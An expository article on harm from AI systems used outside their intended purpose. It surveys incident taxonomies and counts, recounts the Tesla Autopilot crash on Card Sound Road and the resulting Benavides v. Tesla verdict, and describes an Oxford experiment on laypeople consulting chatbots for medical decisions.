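# Harm from AI systems used in ways their designers did not intend

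## What counts as an unintended use, and what harm it does

An unintended use of an AI system is one that falls outside the purpose its maker offers it for, or goes against the maker's instructions, by someone who means no harm to others. Drivers have run driver-assistance software on roads that the manual excluded. Police officers have arrested people on little more than a face recognition match, and lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. When such a use causes harm, the maker may be right that the user ignored the instructions, but the user may still have reason to blame the product.

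### Basic terms

Suppose a company advertises its general chatbot by showing people planning holidays and drafting letters, and warns in its terms of use against relying on the answers in place of professional advice. A man types in his old dog's symptoms, reads that it is probably dying and in pain, and has it put down, though a vet would have found a treatable infection.

The company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The man is the *user*, the person who operates the system or acts on its output. There is no *deployer* in this story, because that word covers organisations and professionals that use a system in their work. If a veterinary practice had put the same chatbot on its website to answer worried owners, the practice would be the deployer. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider means the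 system for, as its instructions, marketing and technical documents show. *Instructions for use* include manuals, terms of use, on-screen notices and disclaimers, so the warning counts even if the man never scrolled down to it. (The EU's AI Act has legal definitions of its own for several of these terms.)

These documents sometimes conflict. If the company had advertised its chatbot as something people could ask about anything, its marketing would contradict its terms of use, and the intended purpose would be open to argument.

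The example is close to a reported case in which a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) includes the case among 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The researchers could not tell whether the decision was wrong, but coded the incident as if it had been.

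### Malicious misuse and system failure

*Malicious misuse* is the use of a system to harm others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which one person can use as a weapon and another can drop on somebody's foot. In 2023, for instance, members of the online forum 4chan used a general voice generator from the company ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. They meant to do harm, and the company did not intend its tool to be used this way.

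A system can also cause harm when people use it as intended. Arkansas adopted an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive under a Medicaid programme. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes both this case and the 4chan one in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. She sorts the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

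| Mechanism | Who means harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developer and, usually, user | Someone builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | User | Someone turns an ordinary system against others | The 4chan voice clips |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attacker | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
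| AI failures | Nobody | The system makes errors, breaks down or shows bias | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | The person in charge misses or accepts a bad output | Reviewers who upheld doubtful accusations of cheating in an English test |
| Integration harm | Nobody | A working system does damage in the setting where people put it | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

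Hoffmann notes that people can misuse AI without malice, but she leaves such cases out of her misuse category and gives them no category of their own. In practice, they fall under the three unintentional mechanisms, along with cases in which everyone followed the instructions.

A system error does not rule out unintended use either. The chatbot in the dog story gave a wrong answer, and the man relied on it despite having been warned against that use. Li and colleagues found the same combination in lawsuits where someone had presented AI-generated falsehoods to a court. They coded both the system's fabrication and the user's failure to check it, and judged that the harm would not have occurred without both. The Arkansas case differs because the agency used the software for its stated purpose.

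Researchers differ on how to classify a student handing in an essay that a chatbot wrote. Hoffmann gives doing homework with AI as her example of non-malicious misuse, in which students may harm their own learning. Li and colleagues put cheating by students under "undisclosed or unwelcome use", because it violates the expectation that a human did the work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which merges 74 published frameworks into one database of 1,725 risks, places AI-aided plagiarism in education under "malicious actors and misuse", beside fraud and blackmail. On the definition used here, whether the use is unintended depends on the provider's documents. Having a chatbot write an essay is an intended use if its provider sells it for writing, even though the student has broken the school's rule. But if the provider's terms forbid passing the output off as one's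 own, the use is unintended, provided one accepts that a student who gains an unfair mark means no harm to classmates.

### What the user knew and what the provider foresaw

Some users do not know that they are using a system outside its intended purpose. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce matter said she had not realised ChatGPT could make things up. François and colleagues count users like her, who "unknowingly misuse the system", among the sources of unintentional harm.

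Other users know about the restriction and disregard it anyway, without malice. NarxCare is a tool for American doctors and pharmacists that gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker stresses that the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them, but many prescribers follow it closely. Many states require them to consult the program before prescribing controlled substances, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant, so a doctor who overrides a high score may have to defend that choice later. According to Hoffmann, patients with chronic pain have had trouble getting medicine they need and have suffered more pain as a result. Better information might have stopped the Canadian lawyer, but it would do little for a doctor who already understands what the score is for and fears losing a licence.

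Providers also differ in whether they foresaw the use. Li and colleagues apply the code "unanticipated use" when a developer fails to anticipate a plausible use of the system. They class this as a fault in the product's release rather than in its use, which treats the failure as the developer's omission. Other providers foresee a use and warn against it, as NarxCare's maker did.

A company may also foresee a use and tolerate it. Suppose the chatbot company sees from its records that thousands of people a week ask about sick pets, but it leaves the warning in the terms and lets the chatbot keep answering. It may have a decent reason. Hoffmann describes how safeguards against malicious requests also block innocent ones, and a filter for veterinary questions would have the same defect, since most people who ask why a dog is limping will come to no harm from the reply. But the company also keeps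 its customers by doing nothing, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason weighed more. Hoffmann had similar difficulty separating intended harm from negligence, because the evidence lies in internal decisions that companies generally do not publish.

The distinction matters in court, where a provider may raise a *misuse defence*, arguing that the harm came from the user's improper use and not from the product. This argument seems strongest when nobody could have predicted the use and weakest when the provider had known about it for years. For cases in between, the AI Act uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

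### Over-reliance

Many of these cases involve *over-reliance*, which means accepting or depending on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A British visa scandal is an extreme example. The testing organisation ETS ran an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom and used voice recognition software to catch people who sat it for someone else. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a proportion that should have cast doubt on the software. The reviewers classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their list.

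Hoffmann thinks two habits of mind probably contributed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to see a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. *Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. In a related problem, *automation complacency*, people who supervise a system that works by itself most of the time trust it too much, and their attention drifts.

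Over-reliance and unintended use overlap, but each can occur without the other. ETS used its software as intended, to look for cheating, and the reviewers still trusted it too much. Over-reliance becomes unintended use when the user skips a check that the instructions require, or uses the output for a decision that the instructions rule out. A person can also use a system for an unintended purpose without trusting it, for instance by asking a chatbot a medical question out of curiosity and ignoring the answer. Slattery and colleagues combine the two in a single category, "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot as well as reliance on AI in a medical emergency. Anyone who uses that category to count unintended uses will therefore include many cases of other kinds.

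### Three groups of harm

Unintended use causes three broad kinds of harm. *Economic* harm is the loss of money, property or work. *Rights-related* harm includes wrongful arrest, unfair court proceedings, discrimination and breaches of privacy. *Physical or mental* harm ranges from distress to injury and death.

Published schemes use finer categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, uses a list from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The list has separate entries for injury, death and psychological harm, one entry for economic and property damage, and one for human or fundamental rights. It also includes harm to reputation, the public interest and the environment. Li and colleagues distinguish 41 harms in 12 categories. The schemes classify some losses differently.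 Li and colleagues treat property damage as physical harm, whereas the OECD list groups it with economic damage. They count the loss of benefits or entitlements as a human rights harm, though the person who loses a payment will first notice having less money. A single event can belong to more than one group. The people whom ETS wrongly accused faced both deportation and the loss of their livelihoods in Britain.

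In the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues recorded 69 psychological harms, 62 financial or business harms, 14 harms to human rights and civil liberties, and only 9 physical harms, including 5 deaths. These figures cover generative AI incidents of every kind, so they are weak evidence about unintended use in particular. Sexualised images account for 46 of the 69 psychological harms, and people usually make such images on purpose. The coders also recorded at most two harms per incident, so the counts leave out any lesser ones.

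Unintended use can harm the user, as when the dog's owner bore the consequences of his own decision. But most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the system at all, such as the patients who suffered pain because of NarxCare's risk scores.

### How often it happens

No one has a reliable count of harmful unintended uses. Li and colleagues come closest to one for generative AI. They took their incidents from two public collections that rely on manual review, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. They could give each incident several codes for what had gone wrong.

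They coded 301 incidents, or 60%, as related to use:

- **Malicious use** (198): someone used AI to help harm others.
- **Undisclosed or unwelcome use** (80): the use defeated an expectation of human expertise, labour or creativity.
- **Improper use** (23): the task needed a professional licence or training, or fell under industry standards, and the user did not properly review the output.
- **Contested use** (7): it was unclear whether anyone had used AI at all, as when a teacher falsely accuses a student of cheating.

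"Unanticipated use", filed under release, had 6 incidents. The four use codes were applied 308 times across 301 incidents, because some incidents received more than one. Of the 301, 198 were malicious, which leaves 103 use-related incidents with no malicious code, about a fifth of the whole collection. If all seven extra codes fell on incidents that were also malicious, up to 110 incidents had some non-malicious element.

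Most of the 103 incidents are in the undisclosed or unwelcome group, where typical complaints concern AI pictures that took work from human artists. Providers sell image generators for tasks like making book covers, so this is an intended use even if readers resent it, and 103 is therefore not the number of unintended uses. Improper and unanticipated use fit the definition better, and together they cover 23 to 29 incidents, depending on overlap. That range is rough, because improper use can still be within a tool's purpose, as when a lawyer fails to check the output of a tool built for legal research. The range may also miss some unintended uses that were coded only as hallucination, meaning a false statement that a system presents as fact. Hallucination was the failure most often linked to harm among people who used a system themselves.

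Reporting bias probably makes the share of good-faith unintended use look even smaller than it is, though nobody can say by how much. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported, while people who use AI at work without permission have reason to hide it. A man who regrets putting down his dog has no particular reason to tell a journalist, and may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. Both collections also miss harm that builds up over months, because they define an incident as a single event.

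Most larger collections sort by intent, so they do not solve the problem. Slattery and colleagues classify the cause of a risk by whether a human, an AI system or something else brought it about, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. "Intentional" means the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. An automatic sorting of the AI Incident Database by these categories gives 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others. It attributes 699 to AI and 281 to humans, with 8 left over. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which draws on the same database, the intentional share was 51% rather than 42%. Hoffmann's check of 200 randomly chosen incidents also found mostly unintentional harm, with AI failures in 89 of them. None of these figures distinguishes the case of the dog's owner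 from that of the Arkansas agency, because nobody intended harm in either and the scheme does not cover what the system was for.

Allmendinger and colleagues do ask that question. A language model applied their codebook to 9,001 incidents, and a second model rechecked a tenth of them. The coding model first identifies the system's intended purpose, meaning what the provider presents it as being for in its context of use, and then the use that led to the harm. If someone used the system for what it is "evidently for", the incident is *within purpose*, even if the harm came from errors, bias or design. If someone used it in a way that does not fit that purpose, the incident is *misuse*, even if the system performed as designed. The answer *unclear* is allowed only when the records do not show how the system was used. For misuse, the model also records whether the deployer, a user or a third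 party was responsible, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it, which the codebook treats as a legal question.

The rule clearly places the Arkansas case within purpose. The dog case is harder to classify. A general chatbot is evidently for answering questions, so a coder could well decide that a question about a sick pet is within purpose, regardless of the terms of use. The more general the system, the fewer good-faith uses the rule will classify as unintended.

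It also puts fraudsters and careless users under the same heading. The paper gives no totals for incidents within purpose or incidents of misuse. The nearest figure is the 3,828 incidents, 43% of the collection, in the domain of malicious actors and misuse, but that domain mostly covers deliberate harm. A better estimate of misuse without malice would come from counting the incidents coded as misuse and excluding those in the malicious domain.

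That estimate would still depend on knowing the intended purpose, which incident reports often leave out. The AI Incident Database found that writing annotations by hand to match incidents with companies' own uses of AI was slow and speculative. It now uses machine-generated summaries, produced after the event. Each gives a plausible statement of purpose that someone could have written before deployment. The summaries help a company find incidents that resemble its own plans, but they are not evidence of what a provider told its users.

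## Tesla's Autopilot on roads its manual excluded

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of features that steer a car and control its speed while a human driver supervises. On the 2019 Model S, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a chosen speed and kept a distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in the middle of its lane. This combination is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road as if the system were off and remains responsible for what the car does.

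### What the manual required and what the car permitted

Judge Beth Bloom described Tesla's instructions to drivers in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which she wrote before the trial over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen, while parked, before they could use it. Each time they engaged it, a message reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, also available on the touchscreen, described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and only with a fully attentive driver. It warned that ignoring the instructions could lead to serious injury or death.

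The car enforced these conditions loosely. Drivers could engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads, even though the manual excluded them. The software limited cruise control to 45 mph away from highways and limited-access roads, but a driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, and the car would keep steering.

The conditions a feature is designed for are called its *operational design domain*, and a software limit on where it will run is called a *geofence*. Tesla did not geofence Autopilot. Tesla (2025) defended that choice in a motion asking Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside. The company argued that Autopilot followed lane markings through cameras and did not depend on maps, so relying on a driver's judgment of the weather, traffic and road was better than setting a fixed boundary. It also argued that a geofence would have kept a safety feature off many roads and reduced the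 data Tesla collects to improve it.

The argument about maps is weaker than it looks, because the car already treated highways and other roads differently, as the 45 mph cap shows. But when the software misjudges the road, a cap only slows the car, whereas a geofence disables the feature entirely.

The 2019 car checked drivers' attention by sensing whether their hands were on the wheel. Drivers who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which locked them out of Autopilot. They could get it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive.

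### Why attention falls as the system improves

When a car does most of the driving, the driver's job is to watch, and people watch badly when nothing happens. Suppose a car needed the driver to step in once every ten miles. A commuter on a 100-mile drive would have to step in ten times, and would soon learn to keep watching the road. If the car improved until it needed help only once in 5,000 miles, the same commuter could make 50 such drives without stepping in. Looking at a phone would have no consequences on those drives, even for longer glances, so the habit would grow until the car failed while the commuter was looking down.

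This is the automation complacency described earlier. Because of it, improving the system makes failures rarer but each one more dangerous, and whether the roads get safer depends on which effect is larger. The instructions do little to prevent this complacency, because a driver can know from the first day that they must keep watching and still lose the habit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make safety recommendations but cannot impose rules, investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash. Its chair, Robert Sumwalt, acknowledged that operators can become complacent because a highly automated system seems so reliable. The board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. Tesla did not respond to the report. In later litigation, the company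 argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can act on such advice, had rejected the board's recommendations.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S early that year, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with several curves, little lighting, and pedestrians and stopped cars beside it. He had Autopilot on and had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, above the 45 mph cap.

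About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while the driver was overriding it. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked beyond the junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

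McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

He had used Autopilot carelessly before. In three months of ownership he received 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart, and often cleared them with the Park-and-Drive routine. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

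McGee said he understood that the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for controlling it, and that it would not stop at signs or lights. He had driven that road dozens of times and said the car had stopped at that junction only because he braked. But he also thought Autopilot would avoid collisions and, in particular, would stop for a parked car. According to The Verge, he told the jury he had expected it to prevent a serious crash if he made a mistake.

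McGee knew he was the driver and thought the car was his safety net. A warning that he must pay attention would not have corrected the second belief, because he could accept that duty and still expect the car to help if he failed. Ordinary driving would not have corrected it either, since a driver seldom finds out whether the car will stop for a parked vehicle. The parties disputed whether he had ever read the manual.

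### The arguments at trial

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, arguing that the car had a defective design and inadequate warnings. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it "as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", so a manufacturer cannot win simply by showing that the user broke the instructions. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, the jury must consider what was technically possible when the company made the car.

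In its misuse defence, Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and had neither read nor followed the warnings. It also argued that no car on the market in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The plaintiffs named three features that the car lacked, including a geofence, which would have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had a geofence. Cadillac had designed that car for hands-free driving, so it needed to choose the roads carefully. The rarity of geofences is good evidence of what buyers expected at the time. It is less persuasive on whether Tesla could have done better, since the NTSB had recommended such a restriction and Cadillac was already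 selling a version of it.

Another was a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla answered that only four cars had one, and that its sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. That answer partly helps the plaintiffs, because the sensor did not measure where he was looking and could have detected one hand on the wheel while he felt around on the floor for his phone with the other.

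The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have provided automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane, but Tesla had the better argument on this point. The company said that its emergency braking in 2019 was meant to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that a wider system would have braked for hazards that did not exist and risked a collision from behind. It said the car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore had conceded before the trial that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

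Causation was hard for the plaintiffs to prove, whichever feature they relied on. Their experts agreed that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that his phone might have distracted him in any car. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of their experts, thought McGee reached for the phone because he assumed the car would compensate for his inattention. He had not said so, and she admitted it would be speculative to say that he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot.

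On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* describes this as the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The percentages show that the jury accepted most of Tesla's case against McGee and still held the company liable, but they don't show which missing feature or warning persuaded the jurors. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that a strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries.

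### The award and the appeal

The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. These *compensatory* damages cover the harm, and Tesla owes only its 33% share of them. *Punitive* damages punish the defendant, so the court did not split them between Tesla and McGee.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
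| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

News outlets round the total to $242 million or $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

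Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of the award against Tesla, and much of the dispute since has been about them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but disagreed about which compensatory damages to count. Tesla counted only its own share, about $43 million, which would allow $129 million in punitive damages and bring its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages and leave the jury's award unchanged.

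In its motion, Tesla asked the court to throw out the punitive damages entirely. It argued that Florida law allows them only for reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeal court had rejected them earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, on what the company called a materially identical record. Tesla also asked the court to cut the compensatory total to $69 million, of which it would owe about $23 million.

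In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that a company that adds one safety feature should not become liable for leaving out others, and that manufacturers facing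 such verdicts will drop new features. That would be a serious loss, but two of the plaintiffs' three complaints concerned missing controls on Autopilot, and a manufacturer could answer those by adding the controls and keeping the feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), whose latest entry dates from 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

### The regulator's investigation and the recall

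According to Bloom, NHTSA had been examining Autopilot since 2017. It later widened its inquiry to cover whether the system's design weakened the driver's supervision, and studied what drivers had done just before crashes. Many had braked or steered late or not at all. The agency found this pattern across every version of Tesla's hardware and in all kinds of crash, so a fault in one generation of sensors is unlikely to explain it. It concluded that the drivers had not been engaged enough and that Autopilot's warnings had not kept their attention.

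NHTSA blamed a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its controls on attention and proper use were weak. Tesla objected in its post-trial motion that the agency reached this view five years after the Key Largo crash, in an unrelated inquiry. The timing limits what the finding can prove about Tesla's knowledge in 2019, though the NTSB had made its recommendations earlier.

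A study of crashes also cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because that requires a comparison with similar driving without it. Tesla claimed in a safety report that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. But if drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, as Tesla instructed in the manual, the figures will partly reflect how safe highways are.

In December 2023, Tesla began a voluntary recall in response to NHTSA's preliminary findings. Cummings thought the remedy would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee's record would probably have led to a suspension from Autopilot that day. He had often restored the feature by stopping briefly at the roadside, which would not work during such a suspension. But Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, so a driver who stayed attentive enough to avoid suspension could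 keep using it where the manual said not to.

NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate. In a letter to Tesla, it noted 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers who had switched the system off by accident. The recall therefore did not end the problem, but the 20 crashes are not enough to determine whether it reduced the problem without knowing how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the recall.

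### The name "Autopilot"

NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggested that the driver was not in control and could lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other manufacturers generally preferred words such as "assist". The Verge reported at the time of the verdict that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had separately accused Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving package as autonomous.

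Tesla's publicity implied more autonomy than the name Autopilot did. Before McGee bought his car, the company released a video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed while it was being made. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so. He added that human intervention would make driving less safe by the following year at the latest. These statements described a quite different intended purpose from the manual's, although Tesla maintained that Musk was talking about future cars.

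All of this may have had little influence on McGee. There is no evidence that he saw the video or heard Musk's claims, though he recalled watching a clip, online or on Tesla's website, of people driving with their hands off the wheel. Cummings admitted that she had no study or data showing that the name confused users. The most direct evidence came from a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small but could still amount to many people. The 7% also excludes anyone who, like McGee, knew the car was not self-driving but expected it to save him from a mistake.

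The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury in his closing argument that choosing the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. Tesla complained afterwards that Musk's statements had prejudiced the jurors. The plaintiffs had originally accused the company of negligent misrepresentation as well, but the verdict rested on the car's design and warnings, so the jury did not decide whether the name was deceptive.

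### What Tesla told its investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must tell investors about risks that could matter to the business, so their filings are dated evidence of what a provider foresaw. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings from before and after each one, matching them by the 24 risk categories of the AI Risk Repository. Tesla had disclosed the category "overreliance and unsafe use" by February 2016, more than three years before the Key Largo crash and earlier than any other company in the study. For 93% of its incidents, Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta.

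A match means only that the company had warned of that kind of harm, not that its filing described the particular failure. Many companies' warnings are vague enough to cover almost anything, but Tesla's tend to be more specific. In a sample of 94 matches, the researchers' main coding model classified 46 of the filings as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use, and 26 of those were Tesla's. In February 2021, for example, Tesla told investors that its vehicles had been in accidents "resulting in death or personal injury" and that it expected more.

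After this, it would be hard for Tesla to argue that over-reliance on Autopilot was unforeseeable, but its main defence does not depend on that claim. Tesla quotes a Florida court's view that a manufacturer does not insure against "all foreseeable accidents which involve its product", and maintains that a driver who has received clear warnings is responsible for ignoring them. A firm can foresee misuse, warn against it, and still have designed the product reasonably. Prudent lawyers also list risks that a company has already done its best to reduce. The filings are therefore stronger evidence of what Tesla knew than of what it should have done, and they do not change the argument about geofences and driver monitoring.

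The warnings also addressed investors rather than drivers. Across all companies, 38 disclosed incidents fell in the broad area of human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance. For 35 of them, the matching passages described risks only to the company, through lawsuits, fines or lost revenue. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. After one of these, a fatal crash, Tesla added its Full Self-Driving feature to its warning by name.

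Tesla is unusual in having disclosed so much. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the event and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies disclosed 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it, which was mostly not yet possible for over-reliance on chatbots. Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of their chatbots, but that is poor evidence that they did not foresee how people would use them.

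## Chatbots consulted for medical advice

The terms of general chatbots are vaguer about medical use than Tesla's manual is about the roads it excludes. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and since October 2025 its usage policies have barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Responding to a lawsuit in 2026, a company spokesperson said in a statement that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*.

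None of this clearly forbids a question about a symptom. Whether the use is unintended often depends on what the user does afterwards, which OpenAI usually cannot see. For example, someone who asks what a rash might be may have replaced a doctor with the chatbot if they then stay at home, but not if they go on to see a doctor.

The share of US adults who use a chatbot for health information doubled in a year to 32%, according to a survey in *Doctor Who?* by Rock Health, a firm that invests in health companies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites polling by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was that they were deciding whether to see a provider. The chatbots' terms tell users not to rely on the answers for this decision. In a survey reported by FindLaw, one in three respondents said they would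 skip or delay care if AI told them they did not need it.

### The Oxford experiment

Whether these people get good advice depends on more than the model's medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were ill and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action in each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The scenario also described his studies and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

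Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario without knowing the intended answers. A participant needed to name only one of these conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers, at most two per person.

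Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then a little under half of the control group did.

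Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than identifying the illness, because a patient who is wrong about the illness can still go to hospital and get care. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose a course of action. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that chatbots lead people to worse decisions than a search engine does, but it is strong evidence that little of what the models could work out reached their users.

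### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation, and found that the loss happened in two stages.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
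| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message lacked some of it. In 7 of those 16, the user described more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to the model's questions. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

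The models made mistakes of their own. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that it had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, though the scenario described a bleed around the brain.

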